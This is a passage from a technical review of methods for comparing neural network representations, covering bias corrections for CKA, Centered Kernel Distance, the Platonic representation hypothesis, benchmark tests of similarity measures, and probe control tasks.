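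The cause is again self-comparison. The denominator of CKA compares each network with itself, so it includes pairs that match a recorded unit with itself, and these pairs make it too large. The numerator compares two different networks and has no such pairs. Chun and colleagues therefore derived an estimator that also excludes these pairs. To test it, they split the electrodes in one region of a monkey's visual cortex into two separate sets, which should have a CKA of 1 on average. The plug-in score and Song's correction were both well below 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

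Murphy and colleagues took the near-zero scores for random matrices as a sign that Song's correction removes the dependence on the number of units. Chun and colleagues point out that it does so only when the true CKA is 0, because the second bias multiplies the true score and so leaves a score of 0 unchanged.

The true score can itself be unclear. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same random representations but treats their true CKA as 1. If the number of inputs grows while the number of units stays fixed, p/(n + p) falls to 0. If the number of units grows while the number of inputs stays fixed, it rises to 1, because with infinitely many random units all the inputs are equally far apart in both networks, so the two arrangements are identical. A score of 0.50 therefore overestimates similarity for these particular units over all inputs,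 and underestimates it for these particular inputs over all the units that might have been drawn.

Researchers can usually record every unit in a layer of an artificial network. When they do, the second bias matters only if they extend their claim beyond those units, for example to wider networks of the same design.

### Centered Kernel Distance

Earlier work, including that of Chun and colleagues and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), analysed missing units separately from missing inputs. Xiong and colleagues worked out how the two kinds of sampling error combine, for a measure they call Centered Kernel Distance (CKD). It uses the same three ingredients as CKA, but subtracts where CKA divides:

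CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y)

When all inputs and units are included, S(X, Y) is ‖XᵀY‖² divided by the square of the number of inputs and by the number of units in each of the two networks. The squared distance between the square and the rectangle is S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y) = 0.5 + 20.5 − 2 × 2.5 = 16.

Xiong and colleagues proved that squared CKD has an unbiased estimator, meaning one that is right on average at any sample size above a small minimum, and that CKA and squared Procrustes distance have none. Their proof uses a simple family of networks. Every unit in network A responds to the inputs in the same pattern. Each unit in network B has that pattern with probability q, and otherwise has an unrelated one. The true values are then

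CKA = q / √(2q² − 2q + 1)

squared Procrustes distance = 2 − 2√q

CKD² = 2(1 − q)²

If a researcher samples ten units from B, the probability of each mix of the two patterns is a polynomial in q. An estimator's average result is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it is also a polynomial in q. Squared CKD is a polynomial too, but CKA and squared Procrustes distance are not, so no estimator can match them on average for every q. The general estimator of squared CKD applies Song's correction to the comparison between networks and Chun's to each network's comparison with itself.

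An unbiased estimate can still vary a great deal from sample to sample. Xiong and colleagues proved that the variance of theirs is at most

C × (CKD² × ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂

With 1,000 inputs and 100 units from each network, ε is 0.021. Using ten times as many inputs would reduce it only to 0.020, whereas using twice as many units would reduce it to 0.011. They therefore recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and units roughly equal. ε does not depend on how complex the inputs are. This is unusual, since the number of samples needed to learn how a single unit responds to every possible image can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in which images vary.

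The result assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one population, that both networks receive the same inputs, and that the units are independent draws from each network's own population of units. It also assumes that the average fourth power of a unit's deviation from its mean stays below some limit for every input, which keeps responses from being too extreme. The constant C depends on that limit, so complex inputs could still increase the error by making responses more extreme, unless activations are bounded.

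In tests on trained image networks, the variance followed the predicted pattern, even though units trained together in one network may not be independent draws. This held both for images like those in training and for images of another kind. The variance of CKA was much less regular. The proof's value for C is far too large to give useful error bars, so Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the variance by resampling inputs and units together. This estimate becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero.

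Like raw Procrustes distance, CKD depends on the overall size of the activations. Doubling every activation in both networks would raise the squared distance between the square and the rectangle from 16 to 256. Xiong and colleagues do not argue that CKD should replace CKA.

### Do networks converge on one representation?

These biases matter for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even when some networks learn only from images and others only from text. The researchers' main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. Better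 language models had higher similarity scores with vision models.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives some theoretical support for convergence in joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. Its theorem implies that an image network and a text network reach the same solution up to a rotation if images and text depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Most language models learn by predicting the next word instead, so the evidence about their convergence still comes from similarity scores.

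The models in this debate differ greatly in width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, followed the original procedure with 204 pairs of vision and language models, which had between 0.19 and 8 units per input. If the units were independent random numbers, the plug-in CKA of unrelated layers would be about 0.16 at 0.19 units per input and 0.89 at 8. Real units are correlated, which lowers the effective number of dimensions and so the bias, but the bias still raises the scores of wide models more.

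Gröger and colleagues correct for this by permutation calibration, which works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and recompute the score. After many shuffles, they take a threshold τ that only about 5% of scores would exceed by chance. For a measure with a maximum of 1,

calibrated score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

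with negative results set to 0. A pair of narrow layers that scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.10 has a calibrated score of 0.22. A pair of wide layers that scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50 has a calibrated score of 0.20, even though its raw score is twice as high.

Reporting only the highest score across layer pairs also biases comparisons between models. Two 2-layer models have 4 layer pairs, while two 128-layer models have 16,384. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so deep models appear more similar. In simulations with unrelated random layers, calibrating each pair before taking the maximum did not solve the problem. Gröger and colleagues instead apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the highest score across the shuffled pairs. They then compare the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima. This accounts for the number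 of pairs, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) points out that a maximum still does not show which layers and dimensions the similarity comes from.

After calibration, most of the trend in measures of overall geometry disappeared. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10, it stayed near 0.85. Calibration changes this measure little because the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01, regardless of width. However, a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are close together, but not in how close they are.

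### What calibration leaves uncorrected

Xiong and colleagues object that a better zero point does not remove sampling bias from the rest of the scale. In the earlier example, a researcher records 200 units from each of two identical representations with 300 effective dimensions. With plenty of inputs, CKA is about 0.40 and the shuffled scores are close to 0, so the calibrated score is also about 0.40. The researcher would rightly conclude that the representations are related, but would greatly underestimate how similar they are.

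The objection is weaker when the only problem is too few inputs. For two layers of 1,000 uncorrelated units with equal variance, a true CKA of 0.60 and 1,000 inputs, the plug-in score would be about 0.80 and the threshold about 0.50. Calibration then gives (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which is the true value. Gröger and colleagues also report that their method closely matches the existing bias correction for CKA. Since they recorded whole layers and drew conclusions about those models, the objection doesn't overturn their finding about the trend. It is more serious for brain recordings and for anyone who reads a calibrated score as an exact measure of similarity.

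Calibration also can't show whether a sample is large enough to test the intended claim. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the nearest-neighbour comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. For one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The lower scores are still far above chance, but very low for representations that are supposed to be converging.

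The drop occurred because a larger collection makes the test stricter. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be just another vehicle, and the vision and language models can agree on it because nothing is closer. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model is a caption that names the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections even with a small fixed k, so the measure can detect fine-grained agreement when it exists.

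The local agreement that remained after calibration in Gröger and colleagues' results is agreement about broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by category, with long captions they generated. Calibrated CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the level between two vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%. In this collection, the high-variance directions that dominate CKA mainly separate broad categories, whereas Koepke and colleagues' version of RSA compares the rank order of all the distances. The high CKA is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' result, which concerns whether similarity rises with ability rather than whether any similarity exists.

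The trend also looks weaker with newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, measuring ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than those models' average did. The trend partly continued on two measures of ability closer to the models' training task of predicting text. It disappeared with a million pairs and k = 10. Scores also fell when each image had several captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) traces part of the differences in raw scores to details specific to a single caption.

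### Noise and the amount of training data

All the corrections so far concern the inputs and units used to compare networks after training. The number and quality of the training examples can also change similarity scores, by changing the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of networks that learn the same rule from separate, noisy sets of examples. For two-layer linear networks they derived a formula for the correlation r between what the two networks learn:

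r = s / (s + 1/(a − 1)) if a > 1

r = a × s / (s + 1/(1 − a)) if a < 1

Here s is the signal-to-noise ratio of the training data, and a is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With equal signal and noise (s = 1), the correlation is 0.17 when there are half as many examples as dimensions, 0 when the numbers are equal, 0.50 with twice as many examples and 0.80 with five times as many. With ten times as much signal as noise (s = 10), the correlation is 0.91 when there are twice as many examples as dimensions.

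Alignment is lowest when a network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly, including the noise. Such an exact fit takes extreme weights, and each network fits different noise. The derivation assumes small initial weights and training inputs that vary along the same directions for both networks. Umar and Laio measured alignment by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. They found the same pattern in nonlinear networks and on real classification tasks, where wrong labels acted as the noise. Networks that performed better on new data were not always more aligned.

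These are real differences between networks, so a correction for sampling bias should not remove them. They complicate the Platonic hypothesis, because a rise in similarity among stronger models could come from more or cleaner training data rather than greater ability. The size of this effect between vision and language models is unknown, because Umar and Laio compared networks that had learned the same task from the same kind of data.

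## Similarity measures tested against known answers

Correcting for sampling bias can make a similarity score more accurate, but it can't show whether the score captures the kind of similarity a researcher has in mind. One way to check is to test measures on cases where the right answer is known in advance. There is no reference value for the similarity of two representations, so researchers use one of two substitutes, which the *ReSi* benchmark calls grounding by design and grounding by prediction. In grounding by design, they train groups of networks so that members of the same group should be more alike than members of different groups. In grounding by prediction, they measure how differently networks behave, then check whether the pairs that behave most differently also have the least similar representations.

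### Matching layers across training seeds

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different initial weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the layer in another copy with the highest similarity score. They counted a match as correct if the two layers were in the same position. Guessing among the nine layers would be correct about 11% of the time.

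Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which scores how well weighted sums of one layer's units reproduce the other layer's activations, found it 45.4% of the time. The rate was 11.1% for PWCCA, between 9.9% and 15.1% for SVCCA depending on the version, and 1.4% for mean CCA.

A result so far below guessing suggests a systematic error. Chance correlations probably inflate the scores of wide layers, and the layers of this network range from 64 units to many thousands. Mean CCA may therefore have rated the widest layers most similar, whatever their position.

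A second experiment fits this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to translate English into German and repeated the test on them. The 12 sublayers they compared all have the same width, and this time every measure did far better than guessing. Mean CCA was right 85–95% of the time and linear CKA 74–96%, depending on where in each sublayer they recorded activations. Mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points, so CKA's near-perfect result on the image classifier does not carry over to all networks.

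The matching test assumes that layers in the same position do the same job in every copy of the network, which is plausible when the copies differ only in their random seed. The test also uses only the order of the scores. A measure passes if the correct layer scores 0.95 and the next-highest layer 0.60, but it also passes if they score 0.21 and 0.20, so passing does not show what any particular score means.

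### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt evaluated similarity measures by sensitivity and specificity, two criteria also used for medical tests. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific if it ignores changes that do not. They compared PWCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance, mainly on BERT, an early Transformer language model.

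The first test, of specificity, relied on the assumption that a new training seed makes little difference. PWCCA failed because it rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA did best, since it rated the two seventh layers as more similar than layers 7 and 4 of the same network. Procrustes distance could tell layers apart only when they were at least four or five positions apart.

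To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted directions one by one from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. They also trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Probe accuracy was 80% on the intact layer. PWCCA detected the change after about 55% of the directions were deleted, when accuracy was 75%, and Procrustes after about 85%, when it was 70%. CKA did not detect it until 97% of the directions were gone and accuracy had fallen to 63%.

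PWCCA's failure probably comes from low-variance directions, which differ between seeds but change little from one layer to the next. CCA-based measures can give these directions a lot of weight, which raises similarity scores between layers of the same network and lowers them between networks. CKA fails because it gives these directions almost no weight.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with correlations. They used the most accurate representation in a set as a reference and measured how far each of the others was from it, both in accuracy and according to the similarity measure. A good measure should rank the representations in much the same order as the accuracy gap. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. PWCCA has no result for images because there were fewer images than units.

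| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
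| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The results in the third row change the interpretation of the first specificity test. They cover 100 copies of BERT that differ only in the seed of their final training stage, in which they learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share many words although neither sentence follows from the other. PWCCA tracked these differences best, even though it was computed only from activations for ordinary sentences. Some of its sensitivity to seeds therefore reflected real differences in behaviour, and had looked like a fault partly because the answer assumed in the first test was wrong.

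All the measures did poorly in the last three rows. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these cases, and that variation from two training stages may be harder to capture. Using accuracy as the outcome may also matter, because two networks with the same accuracy can make entirely different mistakes, and a measure that correctly rates them as dissimilar would have a lower correlation. Procrustes was rarely the best measure in the table but never far behind, so Ding and colleagues considered it a promising starting point for new measures.

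### Six tests in three domains

*ReSi* extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its tests take ten networks that differ only in random seed and correlate the measured similarity of each pair with the difference in their accuracy or in their individual outputs.

The other four rely on design:

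- **Random labels:** some networks learn from correct labels, while others memorise labels that are partly or wholly random.
- **Shortcuts:** the training data contain an added feature that gives away the right label, always for some networks and less reliably for others.
- **Augmentation:** networks train on inputs with different amounts of artificial variation.
- **Layer order:** layers close together in a network should be more similar than layers far apart.

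No measure was best across language, vision and graphs. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. A version of nearest-neighbour overlap ranked first for vision, and measures of this kind also did well on graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

The results for single networks vary even more. The correlation between PWCCA's scores and layer order was 1.00 in BERT but 0.11 in the image classifier ResNet18. On the shortcut test, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups, CKA scored 1.00 for ResNet18 and 0.38 for BERT. Small choices in the calculation also mattered. In the random-label test on BERT, Procrustes scored 0.49 when the researchers first scaled each representation to the same overall size and 0.86 when they did not. Networks that had memorised different amounts evidently differed in the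 overall size of their representations, and scaling removed that difference.

The two prediction tests support the suspicion that accuracy is a crude outcome. For BERT, CKA's correlation was −0.06 with differences in accuracy and 0.48 with differences in individual outputs. For a graph network, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.58, but for ResNet18 the correlation with accuracy differences was the higher of the two, at 0.36 versus 0.30. These estimates are all rough because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks. Each network appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

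The design tests depend on what the networks learned. *ReSi* checked that the networks performed as intended, but acknowledged that networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside. The random-label test is perhaps the most doubtful. It counts five networks that memorised random labels as similar, but Umar and Laio's work on noisy training data suggests that such networks may have little in common, particularly if their random labels differ. If so, a measure that correctly rated them as dissimilar would score lower.

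### Training, architecture and behaviour

Researchers often use similarity scores to compare networks of quite different kinds, or networks with brains. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested measures for this purpose on 19 vision networks, including untrained versions of four designs. They expressed how well a measure separates two groups as

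d′ = (mean similarity within groups − mean similarity between groups) / typical spread

where the typical spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. If networks in the same group have an average similarity of 0.8, networks in different groups average 0.5, and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, then d′ is 3.

Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks with an average d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity, a form of linear regression that neuroscientists often use. Linear predictivity did badly because it is flexible enough to reproduce much of an untrained network's activity from weighted sums of a trained network's units, which gives the two a high similarity score. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units and allows fractional matches, was the best measure for separating convolutional networks from Transformers,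 with a d′ of 1.61.

Bo and colleagues used the networks' behaviour to decide which of these distinctions matters more. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations for 20 image collections, including sketches, faces and flowers, and compared the classifiers' decisions in several ways. Every behavioural comparison separated trained from untrained networks, with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none separated the architectures well, with a d′ of at most 0.61. Across all pairs of networks, the average correlation with similarity in behaviour was 0.70 for Procrustes scores, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for RSA, 0.30 for linear predictivity and 0.22 for CCA.

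These correlations probably overstate how well the leading measures track behaviour. Trained and untrained networks differ so much that a measure that detected little else could still correlate well with behaviour. The "behaviour" also came from linear classifiers that used the same activations as the similarity scores. Harvey and colleagues proved that linear CKA is an average of agreement between linear read-outs, so some correlation was to be expected. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different read-out, such as one that relies on a few units, could favour other measures.

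*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, used the opposite standard. It compared 35 vision networks from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels, and judged a measure good if it put networks from the same family close together. RSA separated the families best, with a d′ of 3.95, followed by soft matching at 3.59, Procrustes at 3.03 and linear predictivity at 2.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that measures separate families better when they allow less freedom in fitting one representation to another. They also concede that their criterion rests on human intuition, since networks from different families may have converged on similar representations.

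Bo and colleagues' behavioural results make that concession important. If convolutional networks and Transformers behave much alike, a measure that separates them strongly is detecting something other than behaviour. This is useful for studying how architecture shapes representations, but it could cause errors when studying whether a network does the same job as a brain region.

### Confounds in the inputs

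The tests described so far vary only the networks. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) also varied the inputs, and produced high RSA scores between networks they knew relied on different features.

One image classifier was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, and another on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, whose position indicated the category. The second network learned to use only the pixel. It classified photographs perfectly with the pixel and performed at chance without it. The pixel did not affect the first network's classifications.

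Dujmović and colleagues measured how far apart the ordinary network placed the ten categories and arranged the ten pixel positions to match. For example, if the network placed cats near dogs and far from ships, the pixel for cats was near the pixel for dogs and far from the pixel for ships. On photographs with these pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. When the distances between pixels were unrelated to the distances between categories, or reversed, the score was much lower. On photographs without these pixels, the score was low in every case.

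The same trick worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch to photographs that other researchers had shown to macaques. They positioned the patch to match the responses of the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. By RSA, a network that relied entirely on the patch resembled the monkeys' cortex as closely as a network trained on natural photographs did. Linear CKA should have the same problem, because it is a version of RSA.

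Real experiments don't place pixels like this, but Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories have a similar structure. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses only shape and another that uses only texture could arrange the categories in much the same way. In a further study, they positioned the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, such as animate and inanimate, instead of measured distances, and concluded that misleadingly high scores are plausible in practice. It is harder to say how often such scores occur in published comparisons. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies symmetry in the inputs as another possible confound.

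RSA scores can also be misleading about which networks share a task when the inputs contain no planted clue. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks that were each trained to output two features of their input. Networks that output the same two features should be the most similar, followed by networks with one feature in common. The RSA scores differed substantially from this pattern because networks represent some features more strongly than others, even when they compute all of them correctly.

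### Synthetic data optimised for a high score

Dujmović and colleagues looked for high scores between different networks. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with synthetic data made of random noise and adjusted it step by step until its similarity score against recordings from monkeys' brains was close to the maximum of 1. At each step they tested whether a linear classifier could recover a task variable from the synthetic data, such as whether the monkey was attending to the colour or the movement of dots on a screen. If a high score guarantees that two systems encode the same information, the classifier should do as well on the synthetic data as on the recordings once the score is close to 1.

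CKA and ordinary linear regression sometimes gave high scores to synthetic data that held less information about a monkey's task than the neural recordings it was compared with. In recordings from a region that helps control eye movements, both scores came close to 1 despite this difference. Even linear regression with safeguards against overfitting could have this problem, depending on its settings.

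Cloos and colleagues traced CKA's failure to its dependence on strong directions. They worked out what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one direction, k, of a large dataset. If λ is the variance along each direction, the similarity between the altered data and the original is about

linear CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / (sum of all λ²)

Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / (sum of all λ)

Suppose one direction holds 90% of the variance and another holds 10%, as in the earlier rectangle example. If noise replaces the weaker direction, linear CKA falls only to 0.99 and Procrustes similarity to 0.90. The version of Procrustes that Cloos and colleagues optimised, which converts the similarity to an angle and rescales it, falls to 0.71. If the weaker direction carried the task variable, linear CKA would still be 0.99 after that variable was completely lost.

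Because of these differences, no single score counts as good for every measure and dataset. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which the classifier could recover 90% of the task information in the recordings. Within a single dataset, this score ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another. They also optimised two measures at once to see which combinations of scores were possible. In the dataset they tested, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not vice versa.

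Optimised noise is an extreme case, since no network produced it and trained networks may seldom match a brain's strong directions while missing the weaker ones. The result also depends partly on the optimisation method, which reaches some solutions more readily than others. Still, it shows that a high CKA alone is not enough to conclude that a network encodes a particular task variable. Researchers can test that directly by trying to decode the variable from both systems.

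### What each test takes similarity to be

Linear CKA matched layers almost perfectly in one test but failed to detect a 17-point drop in probe accuracy in another. Both results follow from its reliance on high-variance directions, which helps it match layers but hides the loss of lower-variance directions that carry information about sentiment. The results are compatible because the first test defines similarity by position in the network and the second by the information a probe can extract.

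In *ReSi*'s shortcut test, RSA perfectly separated ResNet18 networks according to how much they relied on a planted clue, yet Dujmović and colleagues used a planted clue to produce misleadingly high RSA scores. The test images explain the difference. *ReSi* uses images in which the clue no longer matches the category, so networks that rely on it arrange the images differently from networks that don't. Dujmović and colleagues obtained their high scores on images in which the clue still matched, and the scores fell when they removed the clue.

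Both of Dujmović and colleagues' networks also classified those matching images correctly. A high similarity score would be right if the question were only whether the networks behave alike on those images or arrange them alike, but it would be misleading as evidence that they use the same features. Comparing the networks' behaviour would have revealed the difference only with other images, so researchers who want to draw conclusions about mechanism need inputs that distinguish between the competing explanations, whichever measure they use.

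A measure's average rank in *ReSi* depends on the benchmark's choice of six tests, and a benchmark with more prediction tests could produce a different order. Except in its layer-order test, *ReSi* compares only the last layer before the output. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) introduces measures that compare several layers at once and evaluates them on both *ReSi* and Ding and colleagues' benchmark. It, too, describes the performance of similarity measures as very dependent on the task. The most useful test for choosing a measure is therefore one that closely matches what the researcher wants to claim. Someone who wants to show that two language models rely on the same features could train versions that rely on different ones and check whether the measure distinguishes them on the same kind of text.

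Some differences may not show up in any of the standard measures. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* examines encoding manifolds, maps that place a network's units close together when they respond similarly. Even fundamental changes in how these maps were connected barely affected standard similarity scores. A small, unrepresentative group of units could also be enough to make two systems look alike in what a decoder can read from them. The paper proposes comparing the maps alongside any similarity score based on decoding.

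## What probe accuracy measures, judged by control comparisons

Claims that a network represents something in particular, such as grammar or the truth of a statement, usually rest on probes rather than similarity scores. A probe may be able to tell nouns from verbs using a layer's activations even if the network has not learned parts of speech. The probe may have memorised which label goes with which word, the labels may be easy to guess, or the input text may give the answer away. Researchers use control comparisons to estimate how high a probe could score for these reasons alone.

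### Training and scoring a probe

A linear probe multiplies a layer's activations h by a table of weights A and adds constants b, which gives one score for each possible label:

scores = Ah + b

The probe turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for noun, verb and adjective become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the probe's parameters, A and b, to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. The researcher then runs the probe on new inputs and reports its accuracy, the share of inputs for which the correct label got the highest probability. If the property is a number, such as a city's latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the variance that the probe predicts.

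A multi-layer probe passes the activations through its own hidden units, so it can pick up combinations that a linear probe can't. It can also memorise far more, because it has more parameters. For a layer with 1,024 units and a set of 45 parts of speech, a linear probe has about 46,000 parameters, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units has over a million.

### Untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained language networks with untrained ones, whose weights were still random. All were LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and were standard before Transformers. Probes with 1,000 hidden units labelled the parts of speech in news text. They scored 96.7% on the first layer of a network trained to predict words in 63 million sentences, and 93.8% on the first layer of an untrained network. Giving each word its most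 common label scored 89.9%. Training the network therefore seems to have added only about three percentage points.

When Zhang and Bowman cut the probes' training data to 1%, probes on the trained network still scored 94.8%, but those on the untrained one fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% from guessing the most common label. They proposed that an untrained network still encodes nearby words in a scrambled form, and that a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which labels. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word. The untrained networks did better than all the trained ones, so the trained networks' advantage in labelling can't come from preserving the words more faithfully.

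The benefit of training is therefore 3 points or 20, depending on how many examples the probe gets, and there is no obvious right number of examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels instead of the network. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared. Because these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

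The table gives probes' accuracy on the real labels, their accuracy on this control task, and the difference between the two (selectivity). It covers ELMo, a 2018 language model, and a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers.

| Probe | Layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
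| 10 hidden units | ELMo, first | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the large multi-layer probe are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the multi-layer probe does nearly as well on random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered that accuracy by only a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

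Selectivity also changes the comparison with the untrained network. A probe on ELMo's second layer is only slightly more accurate than one on the untrained network. But words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe there gets less help from memorised words and must rely more on other information. The small gap in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the layer learned nothing about parts of speech.

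Simple probes are not always enough, however. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with hidden units was 92.3% accurate, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe. The probe with hidden units scored even higher on the control task, at 93.0%. Requiring high selectivity would have ruled out that probe and missed some real syntactic information that the simpler one could not extract.

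Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asked why memorisation should count against a probe, since knowing a language includes remembering its words. They also noted that the best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74.5% of random labels right, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A layer that makes words easy to identify accounts for much of that success, so low selectivity can reflect the layer as well as the probe.

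More recent studies tailor the control to the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position. The average margin in area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, was 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for another.

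### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to choose the size of the probe, and Zhang and Bowman had to choose the amount of data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced both choices with a score that accounts for the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she needs to send him all the labels.

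In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob has no probe at first, so each label in the first block takes log₂K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train identical probes on that block. Each label in the next block takes −log₂p bits, where p is the probe's probability for that label. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

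Suppose there are 1,000 words and two possible labels. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the property is easy to extract, the probe might by then give the correct label a probability of 0.9, so each of the other 900 labels takes about 0.15 bits and the total is 237 bits. If the property is hard to extract, the probability might be 0.6 for the next 400 labels and reach 0.9 only for the last 500, for a total of 471 bits. Both probes end up giving the correct label a probability of 0.9, but the labels take about twice as many bits to encode when the property is hard to extract.

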